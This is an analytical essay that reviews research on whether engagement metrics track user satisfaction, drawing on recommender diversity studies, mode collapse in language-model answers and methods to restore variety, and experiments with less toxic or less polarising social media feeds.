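| 0.9 | 11 | −5 (user stays away) | 0.2 |

When value is constant, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 triples viewing and reduces the user's net benefit to zero. Raising it further makes the platform's keenest users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. In the last column, the more compelling items are also the better ones, so viewing and benefit rise together until moreishness reaches about 0.65. Above that level, viewing keeps rising but benefit falls.

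Engagement can be a bad guide to what benefits users even when they aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a user wants to learn how to fix a tap, and we subtract 1 per video for the time spent watching. Two good videos worth 3 each give a net benefit of 4, while a drawn-out series of five worth 1.5 each gets more engagement but gives only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. If nothing is very moreish and all items have similar value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit.

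Other models support related conclusions. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users as having a reflective side that decides whether to engage with each recommendation and an impulsive side that decides for how long. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that optimising for engagement can cause users significant losses. It also finds that mixing popular items with riskier ones can reveal what users would value most without reducing engagement much.

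### When reducing engagement helps users

A constraint that reduces viewing helps users if it mainly removes items they would rather have skipped. One user in the table views three items at a moreishness of 0.5, with a constant value of 3 and a net benefit of 3. If a rule removes the content that triggers the impulse, m falls to 0, viewing drops to two items and the net benefit rises to 4. If a different rule leaves the impulse unchanged but removes the content that held the user's interest, s falls to 0 and viewing also drops to two items, but the net benefit falls to 1. An A/B test that counted only items viewed would show the same one-third loss for both rules.

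Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using breaks to tell such cases apart. A reminder to take a break gives the user's reflective side a chance to decide whether to continue. If many people leave as soon as they see the reminder, they were probably watching on impulse, and if they carry on, they probably still wanted more. Autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, gives similar evidence. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A developer could then expect a limit on gossip to reduce satisfaction less than the lost viewing time suggests.

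### Evidence that could count against the argument

A defender of the constraint can use either model to explain away almost any loss. If accuracy falls, they can say that users needed only one item, and if viewing falls, they can say that the lost viewing was impulsive. The goal can also be vague. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) calls it enrichment, which can mean stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users genuinely want. With a definition that broad, a company could pick a new measure after every disappointing test, so it should choose its measure of satisfaction before the test and accept the result even if it is bad.

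The most direct way to test the consumption model is to give people varied lists in user studies and ask how often they found nothing they wanted. If the model is right, variety will reduce this most on long lists from which people choose one item, and much less on playlists that they hear from start to finish. Narrow clicking is weak evidence that readers dislike variety, because someone who reads two of 20 articles can't cover more than two topics. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) finds that part of the gap between the variety of news shown and the variety clicked disappears after adjusting for the number of articles.

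The impulse model requires evidence from outside the session. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend surveying users to check whether satisfaction rises with the length of a visit. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Minimising the difference would be a poor goal, though, because it would also be zero if nobody visited. Platforms can also run experiments that compare feeds ranked by engagement with feeds ranked by stated preferences.

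The number of active users is also evidence of satisfaction, because in the model the reflective side decides whether to visit. Longer sessions and fewer visitors suggest that the content is moreish. But a video embedded in a friend's message can draw someone in before they decide to visit, so some return visits are impulsive. If a safety rule reduces viewing, survey scores and deliberate visits, the simplest explanation is that users are less satisfied.

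### Where the trade-off remains

Even if both models are right, some constraints reduce satisfaction, such as requiring variety when people consume most of what they see. In the three-film example, a user with time for two films enjoys 0.96 films on average from the all-A list and 0.85 from the mixed one. Peng and colleagues simulated a ten-item list with the same odds. Six A items and four B items were best for people who consumed one or two items, but ten A items were best for those who consumed five or more. With a 100-item list, a roughly even mix was best even for people who consumed ten.

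Short lists also favour the likeliest type. Replacing the last item in an all-A list of n items with a B item improves the chance of a hit only if

p(B) > p(A) · (1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the original odds, variety lowers satisfaction in a list of two, because two A films satisfy 52.5% of users and one of each type satisfies 50%. A phone screen that shows only two films may therefore be better without variety. If each film of the wanted type suits the user only 10% of the time, the first B film doesn't help until the list has ten places. If each suits the user 50% of the time but the recommender is 95% sure that the user wants A, the first B film doesn't help until the list has six.

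A rule can also require too much variety. In the three-film example, requiring two B films lowers the chance of a hit to 57.5%, which is lower than with no rule. A better metric also doesn't remove conflicts between users. Takehi and colleagues' method reduced failures among the worst-served users by up to 33%, but average performance fell by about 2%.

Under the consumption model, an assistant that can give only one answer has no reason to vary it, because an answer of type A suits 35% of users and one of type B suits 15%. Offering both would suit 50% but make the reply longer. If the assistant refuses a harmless request, the user gets neither answer.

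## Do more varied recommendations and answers satisfy users less?

If people choose one item from a list of ten, a varied list can satisfy more of them even when its items are worse matches on average. Since 2005, researchers have tested this by showing people more and less varied lists and asking what they think.

### Books, films and songs

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, tested lists of ten books on members of BookCrossing, a site for people who swap books. Their software started with the 50 books that best matched a member's tastes and put the best match first. For each later place, it ranked the remaining books by predicted relevance and again by how much they differed from the books already chosen. It then took the book with the lowest value of

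(1 − Θ) · relevance rank + Θ · dissimilarity rank

where Θ sets the amount of variety. At Θ = 40%, a book that ranks 12th for relevance and 3rd for dissimilarity scores 8.4. It beats a book that ranks 5th and 20th, which scores 11.

Accuracy on past ratings from 10,339 readers fell as Θ rose, with the fastest drop between 20% and 40%. The researchers then surveyed 2,125 members. Each member saw a list from one of two recommenders, at one of six levels of Θ between 0 and 90%, and rated each book and then the whole list on a five-point scale.

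The ratings of individual books generally fell as variety rose, but satisfaction with the list didn't fall with them. One recommender was item-based, meaning it suggested books whose ratings resembled those of books the member already liked. Satisfaction with its lists rose to a peak at Θ = 40%, when on average at most three of the ten books had changed, and by 90% it had dropped below its starting level. The other recommender was user-based, meaning it looked for readers with similar tastes, and variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction with its lists.

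Ziegler and colleagues call the improvement at 40% significant, but it met only the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. About 177 people saw each kind of list. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, a comparison of two lists would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, so the survey could easily have missed smaller gains or losses. Pooling all 2,125 members gives stronger evidence. Members were more satisfied with a list if they rated its books highly, and also if they thought it covered a broad range of their interests. But each member gave all these answers in one sitting, and someone in a good mood may have rated everything highly.

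The two recommenders may have differed because one produced more repetitive lists. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that item-based recommenders are prone to this, and one such system had recommended only Robert Heinlein's novels to one of the researchers. Most readers gain little from a third or fourth Heinlein novel on the list, so a different book can replace it without much loss. A list that already covers several interests has fewer such books to replace.

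In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), Michael Ekstrand and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to compare lists from three algorithms. Users were more satisfied with lists they found diverse and less satisfied with lists they found novel, meaning that the films were unfamiliar. A diversity rule that fills a list with obscure films could therefore lower satisfaction even if users like the mix of genres.

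Robinson and Brown (2021), in *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity*, asked 92 listeners to judge six personalised lists of ten songs each. Two recommenders each produced a plain list, a maximally varied list and a filtered list. For the maximally varied list, the software took the listener's 1,000 best matches, ignored their ranking, and repeatedly picked the song least similar to those already chosen. For the filtered list, it first removed songs in genres that the listener rarely or never played.

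The listeners recognised all the diversified lists as more varied and found none of them too varied. They liked the individual songs on the maximally varied lists less than those on the plain lists, but the researchers detected no change in satisfaction with the lists as a whole. Listeners were at least as satisfied with the filtered lists as with the plain ones. According to the paper's abstract, diversification increased satisfaction. This is true of some filtered lists, but the study didn't show it for the maximally varied ones. Each person judged all six lists, which makes the comparison more precise than using six separate groups, but 92 people are still too few to rule out a modest loss of satisfaction.

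One possible reason that ignoring the order of 1,000 songs did so little harm is that the catalogue had 2.8 million tracks, so even the 1,000th match was in the top 0.04%. Robinson and Brown suggest that all 1,000 songs may have been fairly good, in which case the software was choosing among near-ties. The study gives another reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of satisfaction. One recommender, a neural network, predicted listeners' hidden choices better than the older method did, but the listeners preferred the older method's songs.

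### Personalisation on Spotify and Netflix

Survey participants judge lists they may never use, while field experiments record what people choose, usually without asking whether they enjoyed it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-week experiment in spring 2019 on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had not previously streamed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

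Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user. To see how varied each person's listening was, the researchers computed its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s(c) · ln s(c), summed over podcast categories c

where s(c) is the share of the person's streams in category c. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0. A listener with three quarters comedy and one quarter news scores 0.56, and an even split scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. Listeners also became less like each other, with a measure of the differences between them rising by 6%.

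Holtz and colleagues' own breakdown complicates their description of this as a trade-off between engagement and diversity. Personalisation raised the number of people who streamed any podcast by 36%. Many of these newcomers may have tried only one podcast, and a person who streams one podcast in one category has an entropy of zero. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed something with either shelf. These people's listening became narrower, and they streamed slightly fewer podcasts, by an average of 0.08 each. The whole increase in streaming came from people who would otherwise have streamed nothing.

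The two shelves differed in relevance as well as variety, so the 28.9% also doesn't measure the effect of a diversity rule. A company that wanted variety would keep the neural network and require its ten podcasts to cover, say, four categories, but the experiment didn't include a shelf like that. Someone who dislikes football may skip a popular football podcast whether or not the other nine podcasts are varied.

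Over a longer period, narrow listening could even lead Spotify to lose subscribers. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, which found that Spotify users with varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. But that study was observational. Keen music fans may listen widely and also stay for years, in which case recommending more varied music to other users wouldn't make those users stay.

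The Netflix figures also require careful interpretation. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to the viewing of two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one. They defined engagement as the probability that a user watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing (HHI) | Inequality between titles (Gini) |
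|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is calculated by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the results. Four titles with 25% each give an HHI of 0.25. If one title has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the HHI is 0.52. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly viewing is spread over the whole catalogue and is less sensitive than the HHI to the biggest hits.

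The engagement lost to a diversity rule depends on the best varied selection, and the random selection in the first row is far worse than that. It shows horror films to people who hate horror, and such mismatches probably account for most of the 16% drop in engagement that accompanies its small gain in diversity. The other two rows don't measure the effect of a diversity rule either, because their recommenders do worse than the current one on both engagement and the spread of viewing, apart from a tiny change in the Gini coefficient for popular titles.

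The diversity columns also measure how viewing is spread across the catalogue, not how varied each person's viewing is. If ten viewers each watch only one genre, and each picks a different one, viewing is spread evenly over ten genres but nobody has any variety. If all ten instead watch the same five hits from five genres, each person's viewing is varied even though viewing overall is highly concentrated. Spotify's personalised shelf narrowed each listener's choices while making listeners differ more from each other, so the two kinds of diversity can move in opposite directions.

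The YouTube and Pinterest tests described earlier come closer to measuring how diversity affects user satisfaction, because the engineers changed a diversity rule and left the rest of the recommender alone. In both tests, people used the service slightly more with the rule than without it. But companies are more likely to keep and publish the rules that worked, so these results probably overstate the benefit of diversity rules in general.

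### Differences between users

Variety can benefit some users and not others, which an average can hide. For *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), Sun, Akella and colleagues first interviewed 17 active MovieLens users. Twelve of the 16 who answered the question had felt that the site's recommendations kept them in a narrow category. But of the ten who gave an opinion on this, six said that narrow and broad recommendations could each be useful, depending on the situation.

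The researchers then ran a six-week experiment on 1,859 active users. They grouped the users by how varied their past film ratings were, then randomly split each group among three versions of the site. One version was unchanged. Another had a new row of broad recommendations at the top of the home page, linking to pages with one film from each of 24 clusters of similar films. The third version added a slider with five levels of variety.

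| Past ratings | Version of the site | Logins per month | Films saved per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Unchanged | 10.6 | 1.03 |
| Varied | Broad row | 11.2 | 0.79 |
| Varied | Broad row and slider | 11.6 | 0.69 |
| Narrow | Unchanged | 5.7 | 0.56 |
| Narrow | Broad row | 7.0 | 0.68 |
| Narrow | Broad row and slider | 8.3 | 0.54 |

Among users with narrow past ratings, those with the slider logged in 46% more often than those with the unchanged site. Users with varied past ratings logged in about equally often with every version, but those with the slider saved a third fewer films to watch later per visit. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough monthly total of saved films. For users with narrow past ratings, the total was 3.2 with the unchanged site, 4.7 with the broad row and 4.5 with the slider. For those with varied past ratings, it was 11.0 with the unchanged site, 8.8 with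 the broad row and 8.0 with the slider.

The site's algorithms work from past ratings, so its ordinary recommendations may already have been varied for users with varied tastes. This could explain why these users benefited less from the broad row. It would have added films from clusters that interested them less, while showing users with narrow past ratings good films that the site had never offered them. This explanation would match the survey of BookCrossing members if item-based lists were indeed the more repetitive ones.

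The experiment gives only moderate support for that explanation. Seven measures, two groups of users, two periods and three pairs of versions made 84 comparisons possible, and about four would pass the 5% significance level by chance. The paper reports eight that did. The increase in logins is the most convincing result, because the group with narrow past ratings still logged in more during the three months after the researchers removed the new features. A new row and a slider could also have attracted people for reasons unrelated to variety.

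The survey results at the end suggest the opposite. Among the 219 people who answered, those with varied past ratings were more satisfied with the changes than those with narrow ones. In both groups, people with the broad row reported slightly more satisfaction than people with the unchanged site. Only about one user in eight answered, so the responses may come mainly from people who enjoyed trying new features. Someone may also enjoy browsing a broad selection but find fewer films to save in it. The number of saved films and the survey answers measure different parts of satisfaction, and neither is clearly the better measure.

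If people differ this much, a single level of variety for everyone will suit many of them badly. Réda, Rigaux and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, propose software that learns the right level for each user. It scores a set S of items with a determinant, as Pinterest's first method did. Taking logarithms turns the score into a weighted sum:

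score(S) = 4λ · Σ ln q(i) + 2(1 − λ) · ln det K(S)

Here q(i) is the predicted rating of item i, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between quality and variety. K(S) is the matrix of similarities between the items, and its determinant shrinks towards zero as the items become more alike. For two items with similarity s and a user with no history, the determinant is 1 − s².

Suppose the software is choosing between two pairs of films to recommend. The first pair has predicted ratings of 4 and 4 and a similarity of 0.9, while the second has ratings of 4 and 3 and a similarity of 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the similar pair scores 3.9 and the varied pair 4.9. At λ = 0.9, the similar pair scores higher, at 9.6 to 8.9. Their scores are equal at about λ = 0.74. After each batch of recommendations, the software uses the person's feedback to adjust λ, so that people who respond well to variety get more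 of it. It can also lower the scores of items that closely resemble earlier recommendations.

Réda and colleagues couldn't test the method on live users, so they used a model of users' ratings to supply the feedback. The method also learns from a separate rating for each item. In the book and music studies, users rated individual items lower even where their satisfaction with the whole list held steady or rose. Item ratings alone could therefore suggest that a user dislikes variety when the user prefers the varied list. Occasionally asking the user about the whole list would help prevent this mistake.

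### Why assistants repeat themselves

An assistant doesn't choose from a catalogue, but its answers can still be monotonous. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models often name characters Elara, while other models favour Elias. It cites work that traces the narrowing to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have marked as better and worse. In that work, earlier training on example answers had preserved variety. After preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, drew answers that all had the same meaning. Users would want the same meaning every time on such questions, as long as it is correct, but this repetition is less welcome in fiction.

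However, training on examples doesn't always preserve variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that such training could make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Some models became more varied than the text they were supposed to match. Developers who want a model to write like people should therefore try to match the variety in people's writing rather than maximize variety.

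Preference training narrows answers partly because the people who rate them prefer typical text. When two answers are equally correct, raters tend to choose the one that a model without preference training would have been more likely to write. Even a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this tendency, so collecting more ratings from similar people wouldn't remove it.

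The formula for an assistant's best policy, given earlier for safety training, shows how a slight preference for typical text can have a large effect. Training makes the probability of an answer proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where π_ref is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but raters' taste for typical text adds α · ln π_ref to the reward. Then

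π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose the starting model would tell three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If raters did not prefer typical text, α would be zero and these percentages would stay the same. At α/β = 2, training cubes the probabilities and rescales them, so the jokes appear 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. At α/β = 4, the first joke appears 92% of the time. Raising β would restore some variety, but it would also limit the improvements that the developers wanted from training.

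### How researchers measure the variety of answers

Researchers measure the diversity of a model's answers by giving it the same request many times and comparing the results. Some group answers that mean the same thing and count the groups. Others take the average difference between pairs of answers, much as recommendation researchers do with pairs of items. If three of five answers make one point and two make another, six of the ten possible pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.6.

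*CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible, and found that each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. Nineteen words each ranked among the 30 most frequent for at least three of the six models tested, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Switching to a different assistant may therefore give users less variety than they expect.

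A person who asks for one story may never notice that other users get similar ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from AI could raise the ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more alike. Low diversity across users is therefore weak evidence of low satisfaction, as it was for Netflix's catalogue. Low diversity within a single answer matters more directly, for example when someone asks for 20 café names and gets four ideas in five spellings each.

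### What it costs to restore variety

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a method that needs no retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking for five jokes makes the model produce alternatives to the one it would usually give if asked for a single joke. Developers can also ask for answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

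*Creative Priming* (2026) tested the version that asks for unlikely answers on four commercial models, with 64 answers to each request. Quality scores fell on the two GPT models. Compared with direct answers, GPT-5-nano's score dropped from 90.6 to 83.2 (about 8%) and GPT-5.4's from 89.7 to 85.2 (about 5%). However, a judge gave these scores, not users, and a judge that prefers typical text would mark down unusual answers even if users liked them.

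The loss also depends on the method. The paper's technique, creative priming, uses a second model to write prompts that steer the assistant in different directions. On all four models, it produced less variety than Verbalized Sampling but scored higher on quality than direct answers. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that took both quality and variety into account. Similarly, in the findings on the alignment tax, a better training recipe removed part of a loss that had seemed necessary for safety.

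*Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that with Verbalized Sampling, the model wrote single-sentence snippets instead of full stories when the prompt didn't specify a length, so the researchers set a target of 400 words. Eight snippets may differ greatly from each other and still disappoint someone who wanted a story. Writing eight stories to show one also takes about eight times as much computing power, and the user waits longer unless the software writes them in advance.

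Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling, which asks for them, with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 87.2%. For the small open model Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit on such questions seems to come from asking for a list. A user who wants ten ideas can ask for them without special software, and the only drawback is the time it takes to read them.

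Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) changes the training instead. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), it filters the training data to keep answers that are both good and rare. Suppose a typical story has a reward of 0.90, an unusual one has 0.85, and the developers accept anything above 0.80. Ordinary preference training would teach the model to prefer the typical story, but the filter for rarity makes the unusual one the preferred example. The threshold limits the loss in reward because the method never uses an answer below 0.80 as a preferred example. If the developers set the threshold at 0.88, the unusual story would no longer qualify and the model would learn nothing from it.

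Adjusting a finished model's weights has so far added less variety. The method in *CreativityNeuro* reduced repetition within a model by 2.4% on sentence-length answers and 5.5% on paragraphs, which users would probably not notice. More variety isn't always better, since an assistant can raise its diversity score by giving random or unhelpful answers.

### Varied answers and balanced answers

A varied assistant gives different answers to the same request, while a balanced one presents several views in a single answer. Suppose thousands of people ask whether their country should raise the minimum wage. One assistant gives everyone the same summary of the main arguments on both sides, so it scores zero for diversity even though its answer is balanced. Another argues for the rise half the time and against it the other half. It scores well for diversity, but every user gets a one-sided answer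 and cannot know that others got the opposite one.

A method that makes stories more interesting can therefore make answers to political questions worse. If an assistant drafts one argument for the rise and one against it, then shows one at random, the user gets only half of what they needed. The assistant should show both drafts or combine them. Drawing at random is even worse for factual questions. If the model assigns a 90% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia and 10% to Sydney, one user in ten gets the wrong city.

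Variety and balance may also affect satisfaction differently. Someone who asks for a poem loses very little if it is unusual but just as good. A balanced answer to a political question takes longer to read, and the reader may dislike part of it, as can also happen with politically varied feeds. A student preparing for one side of a debate may want only the arguments for that side. To learn how balance affects satisfaction, developers would have to show people balanced and one-sided answers to the same questions and ask which they preferred, because counting different answers doesn't measure preference.

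## Do safer social media feeds lose users' time?

People may spend less time on a feed that has fewer insults and more opposing views. Researchers have tested this by changing real users' feeds. The results range from a 35% drop in time spent, when an Indian platform showed people random posts, to an apparent gain of about 11%, when academics moved more constructive posts up the feed on X.

### Five rankings on three platforms

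The broadest test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the browser-extension experiment by Stray and colleagues. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election, 9,386 people saw either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit.

Two of the alternatives only changed the order of posts and comments. Uprank Bridging used Google's text classifiers to score each item on six qualities, including reasoning, respect and curiosity, and put the items with the highest average scores first. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for content such as insults, threats and moral outrage. Both moved a typical post by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

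The other three brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Add News filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to topics the person already saw.

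The table gives the change in minutes per day on each site, with the percentage in brackets. The last two columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 (−6%) | +0.15 (+5%) | −0.19 (−11%) | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* (−7%) | +0.48* (+16%) | −0.22* (−12%) | −0.042* | −0.016 |
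| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* (−8%) | +0.36* (+12%) | −0.14 (−8%) | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 (+1%) | −0.51* (−17%) | +0.01 (+1%) | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.38* (−7%) | +0.19 (+6%) | −0.04 (−2%) | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, the gap averaged 40 points and narrowed by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this narrowing would reverse two and a half years of growth.

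In the paper's headline results, daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These averages include participants who never used a given site. Over the whole study, the average participant spent 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, so the changes come to −7%, −11% and +11%. The averages from before the rankings changed (11.2 minutes on Facebook, 4.8 on Reddit and 5.8 on X) are unsuitable baselines because they cover only people with recorded use of each site. Using them would roughly halve the percentages.

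The headline results on time also seem to cover only the two rankings that reordered posts, although the paper presents them as covering all five. They match its separate results for those two almost to the third decimal place. The statistical method probably explains this. It compares treated and control users on the same date and the same number of days after their start date, and the researchers gave the control group a start date that matches only the two earliest rankings. A plain average of the five rankings gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the headline results, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

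### Is X missing out on engagement?

Stray and colleagues infer from the rise in time spent on X that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. The inference is sound, because if outsiders can write a ranking that lowers polarisation and also raises time spent, the company could have had both. Only the result on X supports it, since even a platform at its optimum would lose little from a modest change, as the other sites did.

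The evidence from X is weaker than its statistical significance implies. Among people with recorded use, the treated group initially spent 0.9 minutes a day less on X than the control group and 1.1 minutes more on Facebook. Random assignment can easily produce gaps of this size, and they tend to shrink even without a treatment effect. Because the analysis subtracts each group's starting level, a shrinking gap looks like an effect of the new ranking. If 30% of each gap disappeared, treated users would appear to spend about 0.3 minutes a day more on X and about 0.3 less on Facebook. Averaged over all participants, each change would be about 0.2 minutes, which is more than half of the headline result for each site.

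This can't be the whole explanation. Treated users also started slightly lower on Reddit, where their time fell further, and Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X from the other four rankings. But those four share a control group, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The rise on X also depends on far fewer than 9,386 people. It disappeared when the researchers left out everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the study, a group that accounts for 10% of the recorded days. It makes sense that people who rarely open X wouldn't respond to a change in its feed.

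It is also uncertain whether the change on X reduced polarisation. The researchers altered all three feeds at once and measured each person's attitudes, so the improvement could have come from Facebook. Among people with no recorded use of X before the study, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. This weakly suggests that X contributed.

The best case for the inference is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. It reduced polarisation significantly, and on X it increased time spent and raised the number of likes, shares and similar actions by 24%. Across the three sites together, the estimated change in time spent was −0.06 minutes a day, with a 95% interval of about −0.34 to +0.23, or between a 4% loss and a 3% gain. A company could reasonably accept that range in return for a less hostile feed, but it doesn't prove that users would spend as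 much time on the sites as before.

A separate experiment gives some support to the idea that platforms miss gains in engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week. If the platform's ranking had already maximized viewing, such a small change would have gained little. However, use at night rose by nearly 15%, and some of those viewers may have regretted the lost sleep.

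Time spent on desktop computers is also only a rough guide to what is good for a platform's business. About half of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded less than ten minutes across the three sites. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation would fall further if a platform applied these rankings to phones and to every user, partly because less polarised people also share less polarising material. But the effect on time could grow for the same reasons, and nobody knows whether the gain on X would carry over to phones.

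The paper compares the fall in polarisation it found with the 2.1-point fall that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025. In that experiment, a browser extension moved polarising posts down the feed on X for ten days. The comparison covers attitudes, not time on the site, so it doesn't help settle whether less divisive feeds lose engagement.

### Worse experiences without less engagement

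The frontier between society and business leaves out users' own interests. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether, in the past two weeks on each site, they had connected meaningfully with others, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to between the 48th and 49th. This change is small, but it is statistically more certain than the fall in polarisation.

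Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed political posts to make room. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary of the results, suggests that more news about the other party may be depressing. It also says that the team had no proper cycle of user testing, so a company that refined the same ideas might avoid some of the harm. The fall was 0.050 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.015 among other participants. Donald Trump won the election halfway through the study, which may have made extra political news especially unwelcome to Democrats.

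A company that chose between Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval by engagement would pick the one that users liked less. With Challenging Stereotypes, people took 11% more actions such as likes and shares across the three sites, but reported worse experiences. With Diverse Approval, they took 9% fewer actions and spent 17% less time on X, but their reported experience barely changed.

The experience index isn't a direct measure of satisfaction, though. Someone who learns about a war from Add News may report having seen something bad for the world and still be glad to know about it. The researchers also asked short questions in the feed, including whether the site was making people feel angry, sad or disgusted that day. They found no significant effect on that question, but it got only about 2,300 answers. General well-being, measured in the main surveys, didn't change either.

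The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking had the best combination of results. It lowered polarisation about as much as Add News did, but reduced users' reported experience only a quarter as much. Uprank Bridging, which also only reordered posts, had no significant effect on polarisation, but the difference between the two rankings was too small to show that demoting toxic posts explained it. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the study lacked the statistical power to tell the five rankings apart, so the results don't show that reordering posts reduces polarisation more than inserting new ones.

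### Hiding toxic posts

An earlier experiment removed toxic posts altogether. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through adverts on Twitter (now X). A browser extension recorded their normal use for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them, without notifying them. It hid any text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Over six weeks, the extension hid about 7% of the posts and comments that the platforms tried to show these users, and the average toxicity of what they saw fell by 73%.

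| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 14.3 | 23.8 | 9.0 |
| Change in minutes | −1.3* (−9%) | −0.4 (−1%) | −0.6* (−7%) |
| Change in adverts per day | −2.3* (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | not measured |

The drop in adverts matters most to the company. The count includes the few adverts the extension hid for being toxic, so the drop comes from people scrolling less. At the 2022 price the paper cites for Facebook, $6.72 per thousand adverts, losing 2.3 adverts a day costs about 1.5 cents per user, or $5.60 a year. For 100 million similar users, that would be $560 million a year. Advertisers might pay more to appear on a less toxic site, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that prices would rise much.

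The Facebook result agrees well with the 7% loss under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, even though the two teams changed the feed in different ways and worked two years apart. Together, the two results make a loss of several percent on Facebook fairly believable. The Twitter results don't agree, since the later study's 16% gain falls outside the toxicity experiment's interval, which runs from a 10% loss to a 7% gain. Twitter had changed between the two studies because Elon Musk bought the company a few weeks after the first experiment ended. The 16% gain may also be partly due to chance.

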